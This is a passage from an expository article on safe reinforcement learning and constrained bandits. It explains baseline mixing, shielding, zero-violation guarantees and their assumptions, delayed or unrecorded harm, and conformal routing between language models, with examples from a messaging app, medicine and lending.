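| Calm | sends three messages | becomes annoyed with probability 0.5, otherwise stays calm |
| Annoyed | sends nothing | opts out with probability 0.4 |
| Annoyed | sends a message | opts out with probability 0.6 |
| Gone | nothing | stays away |

Every user starts calm, and the company accepts an average of 0.10 opt-outs per user over the two days. Sending three messages on the first day leads to at least 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 opt-outs per user, twice the limit, because nothing the app does on the second day can undo the annoyance. Nobody opts out on the day the app sends the three messages, so a learner that counted only same-day opt-outs would classify this action as harmless.

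Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme version of this problem in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*. A "safe-but-infeasible" state breaks no limit yet but leads to a violation within a few steps, whatever the agent does. A robot moving too fast to stop before hitting an obstacle is in such a state.

Uncertainty also builds up from step to step. Suppose the learner's only bounds are that three messages annoy at most 80% of users and that at most 70% of annoyed users opt out if the app then stays silent. Each bound is less than twice the true value, but multiplying them gives an upper bound of 0.56 opt-outs per user, nearly three times the true 0.20. The learner can narrow the second bound only by annoying some users and observing how many opt out.

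### Mixing whole episodes

If the operator already has a safe policy, the learner can explore in the same way as the bandit method that sends an untested message to a small share of users. S-OPS, an algorithm by Stradi and colleagues, does this with whole policies. The threshold, τ in earlier sections, is α here, and β is the expected cost of the known baseline policy. In each episode, S-OPS does the following:

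1. It estimates the cost of each action in each state and the transition probabilities, with confidence bounds for both.
2. It picks a promising policy, one that seems to earn a high reward and would meet the threshold if the unknown costs and transitions were favourable.
3. It computes w, an upper bound on that policy's expected cost given the data so far.
4. If w is above α, it runs the baseline with probability λ = (w − α)/(w − β) and the promising policy otherwise. If w is at most α, it runs the promising policy.
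5. It follows the chosen policy to the end of the episode and updates its estimates.

The formula for λ comes from setting the worst plausible average, λβ + (1 − λ)w, equal to α. For example, with w = 3, α = 2 and β = 1.5, λ is 1/1.5, or 2/3, and the average is (2/3)(1.5) + (1/3)(3) = 2.

At the start, each step's cost is known only to be at most 1, so w is 7 in a seven-step episode and the baseline runs with probability 5/5.5, or about 91%. Once the data have reduced w to 2.2, the probability is about 29%. It reaches zero when w reaches 2, even though the policy's exact cost is still unknown.

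The learner has to draw the policy once per episode, not at every step. Suppose the baseline sends one message a day, while the promising policy sends three messages and then stays silent if the user is annoyed. Choosing between them at random once for each user gives an average of 0.10 opt-outs, which meets the limit. If the app drew again on the second day, half of the annoyed users would get another message, and the average would rise to 0.125. The baseline can have few opt-outs when used from the start and still handle users badly after another policy has annoyed them.

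As in the bandit version, the limit holds only before the draw, so it doesn't protect the users who get three messages.

### From a known model to a larger safety margin

Early guarantees of this kind assumed that the learner knew how its actions would change the state. Zheng and Ratliff (2020), in *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a Mars rover that can predict how it will move but not which places are dangerous. Their algorithm works in blocks of increasing length. Each block begins with a fixed number of baseline steps, which make up a tenth of the tenth block, and continues with a policy that is optimistic about rewards and pessimistic about costs. With high probability, every policy's long-run average cost stays within the limit, and regret grows like T^(3/4).

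*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* dropped the assumption of known transitions and reduced regret to order √T. Its algorithm, OptPess-LP, runs only the baseline until the upper bound on the baseline's cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the threshold. In the example above, that midpoint is 1.75. The algorithm then chooses among all policies whose pessimistic cost is within the threshold.

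The first phase can be extremely long because the pessimistic estimate adds a large allowance for unknown transitions at every step. With ten states, two actions, seven steps, a gap of 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires more than 100 million baseline episodes, even if the baseline passes through the same seven states every time. S-OPS avoids this wait by mixing in a new policy from the first episode. According to Zuo and Stradi, Bura and co-authors reduced the effect of the number of states on regret in 2022, and Yu and co-authors reduced the effect of episode length in 2025.

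S-OPS also allows an adversary to choose the rewards, though not the costs. The original analysis gave regret of order √T/d² for small d, where d is the baseline's safety margin α − β. Zuo and Stradi (October 2026) showed that the same algorithm has regret of order √T/d. Their proof rearranges the mixing rule as

λ(α − β) = (1 − λ)(w − α).

The left side grows as the learner falls back on the baseline more often. On the right side, w − α is at most the learner's uncertainty about the promising policy, because that policy would be safe under favourable estimates. The factor 1 − λ is the probability that the learner runs this policy and so reduces the uncertainty. The earlier proof replaced this probability with its smallest possible value, which added another factor of 1/d.

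Even √T/d is large if the baseline is barely safe. Zuo and Stradi's own algorithm, MA-OPS, therefore starts by looking for a better baseline. The learner doesn't know ρ, the largest margin any policy can achieve. MA-OPS makes an optimistic estimate of ρ, finds the policy that seems to achieve it, and computes a pessimistic estimate of that policy's margin. It runs this policy in some episodes and the old baseline in the rest, using the same mixing rule, until the pessimistic margin is at least half the optimistic estimate of ρ.

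For example, the search continues if ρ might be as high as 0.8 and the candidate's margin as low as 0.1. It stops if later data change these figures to 0.6 and 0.35. It also stops if the old baseline's margin d turns out to be at least half the estimate of ρ. MA-OPS then runs S-OPS with the better baseline.

The search doesn't use rewards, so each of its episodes may add a lot of regret. It takes on the order of 1/(dρ) episodes, which gives total regret of order √T/ρ + 1/(dρ). The table compares the bounds for a million episodes with d = 0.05 and ρ = 0.5, and leaves out all other factors.

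| Algorithm and analysis | Rewards | Regret bound | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OptPess-LP | fixed distribution | √T/d + 1/d² | 20,400 |
| S-OPS, original analysis | adversarial | √T/d² | 400,000 |
| S-OPS, new analysis | adversarial | √T/d | 20,000 |
| MA-OPS | adversarial | √T/ρ + 1/(dρ) | 2,040 |

An operator who knows a do-nothing policy with no cost gains little from the search, because that policy already has the largest possible margin.

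No algorithm that is safe in every episode can avoid either term. In Zuo and Stradi's proof for the √T/ρ term, the most rewarding action exactly meets the constraint threshold in one world and exceeds it by about 1/√T in the other, so T episodes are too few to tell the worlds apart. A learner that would be safe in the second world must choose a less rewarding action with probability about 1/(ρ√T) in every episode. This caution is unnecessary in the first world, where it loses about √T/ρ in reward over T episodes.

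The 1/(dρ) figure comes from a set of possible worlds with two rewarding actions, only one of which is safe. Which action is safe depends on the world. Until the learner knows which one it is, it can give the two actions a total probability of only about d/ρ. Each trial of either action provides evidence in proportion to ρ², so an average episode provides about dρ, and the learner needs about 1/(dρ) episodes to find the safe action.

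These worst cases have a single step and three actions, so the bounds are shown to match only in T, d and ρ, not in the number of states or steps, which can matter much more. With ten states, two actions and seven steps, the 1/(dρ) term grows from 40 episodes to a regret of about 1.3 billion in the full bound for MA-OPS, still ignoring constants and logarithms. An episode can lose at most 7, so this guarantee is of no use for the first 190 million episodes.

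### Starting without a safe policy

If the operator knows no safe policy, some violations are unavoidable, but the learner can limit their total. CV-OPS, also by Stradi and colleagues, first searches for a safe policy and then runs S-OPS with it. One part of the search chooses policies to reduce a weighted sum of the costs, while an opposing part shifts the weights towards whichever limit the policies exceed most. The search ends when the policies' average costs are too far below every limit for chance to explain.

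The new baseline is a random choice among all the policies tried in the search. Some of these policies may individually exceed a limit, but with high probability their average costs are at least ρ/2 below the limits. After the search, the learner satisfies the limits in every episode with high probability, so the total excess stays below the constant given earlier, which can be very large if ρ is small.

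CV-OPS assumes that some policy stays strictly below the limits. If the best available policy only just meets them, the learner can use SV-OPS, which always runs the promising policy without mixing in a baseline. Its regret and total excess over the limits both grow like √T.

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* also gives a method for learners that don't know a safe policy. The method penalizes cost and uses a safety margin that shrinks over time. It bounds the total violation by a constant, but episodes below the cost threshold can offset episodes above it. The learner must know a cost below the threshold that some policy achieves, but not which policy achieves it.

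An operator may also know that a policy is safe without knowing how safe it is. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) show in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that a learner can estimate conservatively how safe such a policy is and still have no violations. Their setting has several rewards, such as speed and energy use, and the operator may not yet have decided how to weigh them. One of their algorithms explores safely once and can then compute a safe policy for any weighting without acting in the real environment again.

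### Limits at every step

If each step matters separately, the limit has to apply to each step, not just to the episode's total. Researchers define such per-step limits in different ways.

The "stepwise" limit in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* applies to the expected cost at a given step, averaged over the states the agent might be in. Suppose that on the second day 90% of users are calm and 10% are annoyed, and the app sends nothing to the annoyed ones. Each annoyed user has a 40% chance of leaving, but the expected opt-out rate across all users is 0.04, which is within a limit of 0.10.

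*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* applies the limit to the action taken in each state the agent reaches. According to the paper, earlier methods for this stricter limit needed one of two kinds of prior knowledge. A known safe action for every state is enough if only actions can be unsafe. When states can be unsafe too, the learner needs a known safe subgraph, a set of states and actions from which no transition leads to an unsafe state. In the app, this would mean knowing in advance that one message a day keeps a calm user calm.

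The paper's method, LSVI-AE, starts without either and tries potentially unsafe actions early to rule them out for the rest of the run. It penalises an action only if even the most favourable estimate of its cost is over the limit. In episode k, the penalty is at least k times the estimated excess. If an episode has ten steps with a reward of at most 1 each, then by episode 1,000 an estimated excess of 0.01 carries a penalty of at least 10, which equals the maximum total reward for the episode.

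The total excess over K episodes of H steps each grows like √K. The paper also proves a lower bound of order √(HK), so no method without prior knowledge can do much better as K grows.

### Violations in deep reinforcement learning

Most of these guarantees depend on counting how often the learner has visited each state. A robot with a camera almost never sees exactly the same image twice, so counts are useless. Deep reinforcement learning instead uses a neural network to estimate the cost of states the robot has never been in. Nobody has a reliable bound on the network's errors, so the proofs no longer apply, and researchers measure violations experimentally.

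Many methods reduce costs by the end of training but not at the beginning. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) introduces COX-Q, an algorithm designed to control the costs incurred during training. COX-Q learns from stored experience and explores by shifting the current policy's actions towards those that might earn more reward. If a shift would take the expected cost over the limit, COX-Q shortens it. For example, if the limit is 10, the expected cost is 8 and the full shift would add 4, COX-Q makes only half the shift. In states where the expected cost is already over the limit, it chooses a direction that should raise the reward without raising the cost.

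This depends on the estimate of 8. If the true cost is 12, half the shift moves the agent further over the limit. Li and colleagues say that the method doesn't control costs effectively while the estimates are poor, especially early in training. In their simulated navigation tasks, where costs were rare, the network at first underestimated them and the agent exceeded its limit. They concluded that this underestimation was a bigger problem than how the agent explored.

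They also counted collisions and off-road events in a driving simulator over 512,000 training steps, leaving out the first 5,120:

| Method | Overtaking | Intersection | T-junction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CPPOPID | 3,697 | 4,969 | 5,513 |
| TQC-ORAC | 3,215 | 3,589 | 3,837 |
| SACLag | 1,570 | 1,755 | 1,965 |
| COX-Q | 1,665 | 1,123 | 1,794 |
| CAL | 1,544 | 739 | 1,675 |

COX-Q had about half as many unsafe events during training as TQC-ORAC, which explores optimistically without limiting safety violations, but it still had one about every 450 steps at the intersection. CAL, an earlier method, had the fewest in all three scenarios, but it learned worse policies. In 2,000 test drives per scenario, COX-Q had 99, 12 and 21 collisions, compared with 186, 23 and 36 for CAL. On real roads, an operator who chose COX-Q over CAL would have had more crashes during training but a safer driver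 afterward.

The researchers trained each method only once per scenario, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. They also set the limit so close to zero that the car counted as over it throughout training. The experiment shows how well the methods reduce cost when the car is over the limit, but not whether they can keep to a limit that is achievable from the start.

### Learning on real robots

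Recent robot experiments have had better results because the robot starts with a safe policy and a rough model of its own movements. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, which can switch to the safe policy mid-episode. Before each step, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost if the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the safe policy. If the sum reaches the budget, the safe policy acts instead.

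Suppose the budget is 2, the cost so far is 0.8, and there is no discounting. If the pessimistic estimate for the proposed action is 1.0, the total would be 1.8 and the robot takes the action. If the estimate is 1.3, the total would be 2.1 and the safe policy takes over. SOOPER has to make this comparison before the action, because afterwards the safe policy may no longer be able to keep the total within the budget. In the app, switching to one message a day is too late once three messages have annoyed the user.

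Between episodes, SOOPER trains in a model learned from the data. A simulated run ends as soon as the safe policy would take over, and the learner receives a cautious estimate of the reward the safe policy would still collect. The learner therefore avoids handing over to the safe policy whenever it can find a better route that is safe. It also receives a bonus for going where the model is uncertain, because better data there let it run longer without the safe policy.

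Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that made 60 decisions per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The safe policy came from a physics simulator. Training on the real car roughly doubled the reward relative to the safe policy, and the average cost stayed within the limit throughout training. The researchers report means and standard errors over five runs, so a single drive could still have exceeded the limit. In five simulated tasks, SOOPER also kept its average cost within the limit throughout training.

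Their theorem guarantees a limit on expected cost in every episode, with high probability. It requires a smooth system with a known bound on its complexity. The safe policy must also satisfy the limit in every model that is plausible at the start and, from any state, have an expected cost no higher than that of the best permitted policy. The version in the experiments measures uncertainty by how much several neural networks disagree. It works well in the tests but doesn't have this guarantee. The researchers list limits on particular states and learning without a reset after each episode as open problems. Learning without resets matters when a system serves people, because a company can't return an annoyed user to the starting state as someone can with a toy car.

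In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) handle uncertainty about how the robot moves by drawing many possible models at random. A new policy must satisfy a slightly tightened limit in all of them. If at least one model is close to how the robot actually moves, the policy is also safe on the real robot.

The number of models needed rises steeply with the number of variables describing the robot's state. Suppose a random model has a one in ten chance of being close to the truth for each variable. With two variables, about 300 models give a 95% chance that at least one is close for both. With four variables it takes about 30,000, and with eight about 300 million. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be large, but report that far fewer models were enough in practice. They tested the method in simulation and on a real robot. They also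 assume that at least one policy is safe in every model allowed at the start, and say that without prior knowledge safety is generally "ill-posed".

Other robots have a safety layer that adjusts each action to keep the robot within fixed limits. According to *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one such layer, ATACOM, is effective and quick to compute, but it slows learning, mostly early in training.

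### Shielding

A shield checks the agent's choice in each state against a list of permitted actions. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the shield as leaving a permitted choice unchanged and replacing any other choice with a permitted action. The paper's agent takes the permitted action with the highest estimated reward.

The designer draws up the list by using a model of the environment to compute the risk of each action, including its later effects. In the app, a shield with a threshold of 0.10 would forbid sending three messages to a calm user even before the app had lost any users, because the modeled risk is at least 0.20 by the end of the second day. This shield is stricter than mixing whole episodes, which would let the app send three messages to half of its users.

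*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests shielding in small grid worlds, including one where the agent can slip into lava. The software computes the risks once, before training, then removes forbidden actions from the agent's options at every step. With risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the agent earned a high reward early and had few violations. Without a shield, it also reached a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training. The software generates the model of the environment itself, which is much easier for a grid world than for phone users.

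If the model comes from data, the shield may permit the wrong actions. Suppose the company knows that 40% of annoyed users opt out, but has tried sending three messages to only five people. If at most one of them became annoyed, the estimated risk is at most 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 and the shield permits the action. The true risk is 0.20, but the shield makes this mistake about 19% of the time.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the single estimate with a set of plausible transition probabilities. If one user in a sample of five was annoyed, the simple 95% formula gives an upper bound of about 0.81 on the chance of annoyance and 0.32 on the risk, so a shield based on the bound would forbid the action. The paper's shield restricts the agent's action probabilities and becomes less strict as data accumulate. It is safe with high probability both during and after training.

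A shield that forbids an action also prevents the agent from collecting data on that action. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding*, the agent updates its shield as it learns and must consider exploring beyond the permitted actions. The paper describes this as a trade-off between safety and exploration.

Old records may not help if the operators were careful. Operators usually stop a robot when it gets close to an obstacle, so the records end in states that look safe even though the robot would have crashed a moment later. Xue and colleagues try to recognize such states without new trials. They give a language model a written description of what is unsafe and have it write a deliberately cautious cost function. They then use a model of the robot's movements, learned from the same records, to simulate how the recorded situations might have continued, and train the policy on the simulated violations.

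In simulated tasks, this reduced violations for several existing methods. The researchers check that each cost function flags every recorded violation, and that it flags neither too many nor too few of the safe states. If the records contain no violations, only the second check is possible, and a cost function could pass it while missing the dangerous states.

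## What a zero-violation guarantee assumes

Many safe methods come with a theorem of the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner commits zero violations in T rounds", which holds only under certain conditions. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) makes typical assumptions in its bandit version: an action's reward and safety score are linear in its features, apart from noise; the limit applies to the expected score; and the learner already has a strictly safe policy. Most of these theorems also assume that average costs stay the same over time, that each outcome arrives before the next decision, and that the recorded cost is the harm the operator wants to avoid.

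If one of these conditions is false, the learner can break the limit while its confidence bounds indicate that it is safe. For example, the app may send an untested message to 5.3% of users because A's opt-out rate is assumed to be 0.05. If A's rate were 0.08, the expected opt-out rate could reach 0.129 in the first round.

### With probability at least 1 − δ

The guarantee's probability refers to repeated runs of the whole learning process. In at most a fraction δ of runs, an unlucky sample may lead the learner to take an unsafe action. If a company runs 500 separate deployments at δ = 0.01, it should expect up to about five to violate a constraint. If each deployment independently had exactly a 1% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one violation among the 500 would be over 99%.

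The theorem doesn't limit how bad those five can be. A learner might exceed the threshold once by a tiny amount, or it might send C to everybody. *Bandits for Efficient Experimentation* goes further than most work in this area because it also bounds regret when its algorithm takes unsafe actions.

The number of sends needed grows slowly as δ shrinks. By the simple formula, showing that B is within the limit at an observed rate of 0.08 takes about 6,600 sends at δ = 0.01 and 12,400 at δ = 0.0001. At δ = 0.0001, the expected number of failures among 500 deployments is at most 0.05.

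But δ covers only the chance that random variation in the data misleads the learner. In Li and colleagues' proof, for instance, the learner first estimates how safe its baseline is and then explores. Each phase has a failure probability of at most δ/2, so the total is at most δ. None of that total covers the possibility that the model itself is wrong.

### A wrong cost model

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* tested what a wrong model does to SafeOpt, the method that tunes a system by trying one setting after another. SafeOpt's confidence bounds need an upper limit on the function's "RKHS norm", a number that is larger for functions that vary more strongly. The researchers ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on the same function with each of three kinds of bound:

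| Confidence bounds | Runs with an unsafe trial |
| --- | --- |
| Valid formula, true norm of 10, δ = 0.01 | 0 |
| Valid formula, wrong norm of 2.5, δ = 0.01 | 1,338 |
| Common shortcut: two standard deviations | 2,862 |

At δ = 0.01, about 100 failures would have been consistent with the theorem. The wrong norm led to 13 times as many.

Success with the shortcut on past problems is weak evidence that it will work on the next one. In another test on 100 functions, its bounds missed part of the true function in 27% of datasets on average, but this failure rate varied widely between functions, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points.

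Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) write in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that, to their knowledge, all earlier implementations used such shortcuts. They also know of no way to derive a limit on the norm from what engineers usually know about a machine. A very high guess may make SafeOpt too conservative to try settings beyond its starting ones. *PACSBO* (2024) estimates the norm from data, but it still assumes that the function belongs to the class for which the norm is defined.

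Fiedler and colleagues' own method, LoSBO, relies for its safety on a limit L on how steep the function is and a limit E on the measurement error. If performance must stay above h and the learner measures y at one setting, another setting is safe when

y − E − L × distance ≥ h.

LoSBO enlarges the safe set by SafeOpt's rule, with y − E in place of the statistical lower bound. If both limits, E and L, are correct and the starting settings are safe, LoSBO never tries an unsafe setting, so the guarantee needs no δ. There is no proof that LoSBO will find a good setting, although it did well in simulations. Engineers can sometimes derive L from physics or a detailed simulation. They can't estimate it safely by trial, because those trials would already have to be safe.

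Linear models have a similar problem. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) considers learners whose only task is to find the good actions. Such a learner can allow for deviations from a linear model if it knows how large they can be. If it knows only that the model is wrong, it is effectively no better off than a learner with no model. Without a model, the app has no safe way to move on from A.

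### A buffer for noise

Even a correct model of mean cost doesn't protect the individual patient, because an action with a safe mean can still have a harmful outcome. Dragazis and Pacchiano therefore limit the realised cost. In their August 2026 paper, a patient with features x who receives dose a has the cost

C = g(a) × (x·μ + noise),

where μ is an unknown list of weights and g(a) is the share of the full effect that the dose produces. A dose is permitted if

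g(a) × (x·μ + κ√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ.

The second term in the brackets is the buffer. The number κ limits how widely the noise varies. By a standard inequality, the noise exceeds the buffer with probability at most δ, and when it doesn't, the cost stays within τ. For κ = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the buffer is 0.49, more than the mean toxicity of 0.4 in the earlier example. Because x·μ is unknown, the algorithm uses the highest value its confidence bounds allow. It then gives the largest permitted dose, or none if even an optimistic estimate predicts no benefit.

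The operator doesn't have to supply a safe action because a dose of zero is always safe in this model. This works only if doing nothing is harmless, which isn't true for a patient who urgently needs treatment.

The method also requires the action to be a single number. Since g rises with the dose, the permitted doses run from zero to some maximum, and the algorithm only has to find that maximum. For two drugs given together, it would need to find a boundary in two dimensions. The app's three messages don't lie on a scale. The curve g must also be the same for every patient.

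For d features and T rounds, regret grows like d√T. In tests with ten thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0, the realised cost exceeded the limit in 0.02% of rounds, compared with 13–24% for an algorithm that limits only the mean. Much of the difference is by design, because when an algorithm may choose a mean cost right at the limit, the realised cost will often exceed the limit by chance.

The researchers also ran a test on NASA battery data, with electric current as the dose, voltage change as the reward and temperature as the cost. They fitted a linear model to about half of the data and treated that model as the truth, so the test can't show what happens when real costs aren't linear. They leave a thorough clinical study to future work.

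The buffer is too small if the noise is larger than κ allows. In the earlier example, once the doctor knows the mean, patients may receive 56% of the full effect. If the true standard deviation were 0.4 instead of 0.2, about 11% of them would exceed the limit, compared with the permitted 5%. At 0.3, just over 5% would exceed it, because the buffer is wider than normally distributed noise requires.

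### Costs that drift

A confidence bound on B's opt-out rate assumes that B has one fixed rate. Suppose the app has sent B 10,000 times at a rate of 0.08, and the rate then jumps to 0.12 because users have grown tired of the message. If the app pools all its data, its upper bound stays below 0.10 for about another 2,400 sends. If it had sent B 100,000 times before the jump, it would take about 72,000 more. An app that used only the latest 10,000 sends would react after about 1,600 in either case, but its bounds would never become narrower than 10,000 sends allow. (ParetoBandit gives old observations less weight for a similar reason.)

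In *Safety in the Face of Adversity*, Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy (2025) prove that zero violations are still possible if costs change slowly. Their learner must be given the maximum amount that any action's cost can change between rounds. It tightens the cost limit by that amount and chooses the best action whose latest observed cost is within the tightened limit, so the action is still safe in the next round. Without a maximum on the change, a sudden jump could make any action unsafe before the learner could respond.

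If B's opt-out rate could rise by at most 0.0001 a day, the app could add that amount to its upper bound every day. Starting at 0.094, the bound would reach 0.10 after about two months, and the old data would no longer be enough. The app can't directly use the method of Hamoud and colleagues, because their learner observes the costs of all actions after each round. The method also needs a safe starting point and, in every round, some action that is within the limit by a fixed margin. Caution also leads to lasting losses. If the costs keep changing by 0.0001 per round, the regret bound allows a loss on the order of 0.01 per round for as long as the learner runs.

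In medicine, one way to get fresh data is to return to standard care from time to time. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) alternates between SafeOpt and standard care when patients change gradually. It adds the new standard-care data to the set it uses to calibrate its safety check and gives older cases less weight.

### A loan that defaults after 90 days

Suppose a lender pilots a new type of loan and wants at most 10% of borrowers to default. The true default rate is 25%, and the lender learns of each default 90 days after making the loan. It makes 40 of these loans a day, and its software counts every loan as good until it defaults.

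After 185 loans without a default, the simple 95% upper bound on the default rate falls to 10%, so on the fifth day the software classifies the loans as safe. By day 90 the lender has made 3,600 loans. About 900 of the borrowers will default, 540 more than the limit allows. The first defaults appear then, but they are a small share of all the loans on record, so the upper bound doesn't rise above 10% again until about day 134, after roughly 5,300 loans.

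The mistake was to count pending loans as observations. If the lender had made 100 loans and waited for all the outcomes, it would have seen about 25 defaults, which is enough to stop. It could also cap pending loans at, say, 100. Then at most 100 borrowers could default before the first result arrives, but the lender would learn much more slowly.

Doctors face the same choice between waiting and acting on incomplete data. In *Handling Incomplete or Late-Onset Toxicities in Early-Phase Dose-Finding Clinical Trials*, Yin, Mander and colleagues (2024) reviewed 141 trials with designs that use partial follow-up. In trials with the most common model-based design, the median period for observing serious side effects was 12 weeks. One pancreatic cancer trial lasted 75 weeks, and Yin and colleagues estimate that it would have taken 162 weeks if every dose decision had waited for complete data. The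 trial's rules required two patients to finish follow-up before anyone received a higher dose, but the fifth patient received a higher dose when only the first had finished.

A trial example in *Bayesian data augmentation dose finding with continual reassessment method and delayed toxicity* (2014) shows what can happen between a decision and its outcome. All three patients given the fourth dose level had serious side effects, and the trial went back to the third level.

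*Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (2026) shows that in linear bandits, delays unrelated to the outcome only add a separate term to regret, while delays that depend on the outcome are harder to handle. Loan delays depend on the outcome, because a default shows up early and a good loan is certain only at the end of its term. These results concern lost reward rather than constraint violations, so even a small added regret could include many unsafe decisions.

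A learner may never see some outcomes. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (Gaikwad, 2026) studies classifiers that learn from labels, such as "fraud" or "no fraud", which are lost if they arrive after an observation window closes. On the hardest problems, the number of examples needed is inversely proportional to the share of label information that gets through. If a quarter gets through, the learner needs four times as many examples. The share of information lost can be larger than the share of labels lost, because the labels that arrive in time may be a biased sample.

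### Harm that nobody records

A guarantee covers only what the system records, and some annoyed users mute or delete the app without opting out. Suppose message B annoys 20% of users but only 40% of those users opt out. The recorded rate is 8%, which is below the 10% limit, so B passes the test, and more data only bring the learner's estimate closer to the wrong figure. If the company knew that at least 80% of annoyed users opt out, it could keep annoyance below 10% by lowering the opt-out threshold to 8%.

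Cancer trials often use a narrow measure of harm too. *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus* (2026) reviews 722 methodological papers. Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues write there that conventional early trials usually record toxicity as a yes-or-no event, often a severe side effect in the first treatment cycle. Milder symptoms that last for months don't count, although they may make a patient stop treatment. Of the 491 new designs in the review, only four used patients' own reports to choose a dose.

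Late side effects can also be missing from the record. Yin and colleagues cite data on the cancer drug bortezomib, in which 54% of the serious side effects occurred after the first cycle. With the same timing, a dose that harmed 30% of patients would seem to harm about 14% if researchers stopped counting after one cycle.

### Checks without a cost model

Conformal methods assume nothing about the shape of the cost function. They use past cases to choose a cut-off and assume that old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

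*Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin and Bauer, 2026) uses such a method to decide which prompts a cheap language model, Mixtral-8x7B, can answer instead of GPT-4. A violation is a prompt that the cheap model gets wrong and GPT-4 would get right. A simple classifier scores each prompt, and the router sends those above a cut-off to the cheap model. On separate calibration data, the method picks the lowest cut-off for which an upper bound on the violation rate is at most α. This is meant to guarantee that the true violation rate among prompts sent to the cheap model exceeds α with probability at most δ, which was 0.10 in the tests.

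| | Maths problems | General knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted violation rate α | 30% | 20% |
| Violation rate, conformal cut-off | 28.0% | 19.1% |
| Violation rate, ordinary tuning | 31.7% | 19.6% |
| Prompts to the cheap model, conformal | 36.7% | 90.3% |
| Prompts to the cheap model, ordinary tuning | 59.6% | 92.6% |

These figures come from a single split of the data, so they aren't strong evidence for the 90% guarantee. The proof also has a weak point, because its upper bound is valid for one cut-off chosen in advance, but the method searches through many. Uddin and Bauer point to a stricter version that tests the cut-offs in a fixed order, starting with the most cautious.

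The guarantee can fail if the prompts change after calibration. It also covers only the average violation rate, so the rate for one subject may be well above α.

No check of this kind can establish a rate of zero. Even if none of 300 calibration cases failed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without a failure. The cases must also include outcomes of the action in question. Collecting them is harmless when they are stored answers from a language model, but to calibrate a check for message B, the app must first send B to users.

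### What to monitor

The guarantees are useful even when some assumptions are uncertain. A valid theorem rules out violations caused by small samples, or by checking the data repeatedly and acting on a lucky result. In the SafeOpt experiment, correct bounds prevented every unsafe trial.

A model can also be wrong without being dangerous. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) points out that an agent stays safe as long as its model's worst case is at least as bad as reality. If the app assumes that three messages annoy 80% of users but the true figure is 50%, it loses some clicks but breaks no limit.

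An operator can check some of the assumptions against data, but only in part:

| Assumption | What to monitor | What these data cannot show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The baseline is safe | The baseline's own cost | Harm from the baseline that nobody records |
| The cost model is right | Prediction errors for actions already taken | Errors for actions nobody has tried |
| Noise stays within its limit | The spread of outcomes and the worst ones | Extremes too rare to appear in the sample |
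| Costs are stable | Recent outcomes compared with older ones for the same action | A sudden change tomorrow |
| Outcomes arrive in time | The number and age of pending outcomes | Harm that appears after follow-up ends |
| Records are complete | A random sample of people with no recorded harm | Harm that people don't notice or won't report |

The last check needs new data. For example, the company could contact 300 randomly chosen users who received B and didn't opt out. If all of them replied and none was annoyed, the 95% upper bound on the share of annoyed users in this group would be about 1%. If only half replied, the result would be much weaker evidence, because annoyed users may be less likely to answer.

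The operator also needs to decide in advance when to return to the baseline. Suppose 130 of the next 1,000 people who receive B opt out. If B's true opt-out rate were 0.10, a result this high would occur about once in a thousand times. The app should go back to A while the company looks for the assumption that failed, but by then the 130 users have already opted out.

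## Single decisions with irreversible harm

Some decisions come up only once or a few times, and one person or system bears all of the harm, which nothing later can offset. A surgeon who chooses the wrong operation can't make up for it on the same patient and may never see another case like it. The app's opt-outs are irreversible too, but each is a small loss, and the company faces the same decision again with the next user. After 130 opt-outs, the app can go back to A and lose fewer of its next 1,000 users.

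### What exploring is worth to one patient

Suppose a doctor's standard treatment helps 60% of patients. A new treatment helps either 40% or 70%, and the doctor considers both equally likely. Its expected success rate is 55%, so if the doctor has only one patient to treat, the standard treatment is the better choice. Trying the new one would teach the doctor something, but information has value only if it can change a later decision, and there is no later patient to treat.

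A second patient doesn't change this. If the first patient recovers on the new treatment, the probability that it is the better one rises from 50% to 64%, and its expected success rate rises to 59%. That is still below the standard treatment's 60%, so the doctor would give the second patient the standard treatment whatever happened to the first.

The answer is different when there are many patients. Testing the new treatment on 100 patients leads to five fewer recoveries on average, but it almost certainly shows which recovery rate is right. There is a 50% chance that the rate is 70%, in which case each later patient's chance of recovery rises by ten percentage points. The average gain is therefore five points per later patient, which makes up for the recoveries lost in the trial after about another 100 patients.

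The argument applies only to learning by taking the risky action itself. If a blood test could show beforehand which rate is right, the doctor would give the new treatment in half of such cases and the standard one in the other half. The patient's chance of recovery would rise from 60% to 65%, even though the doctor makes only one decision.

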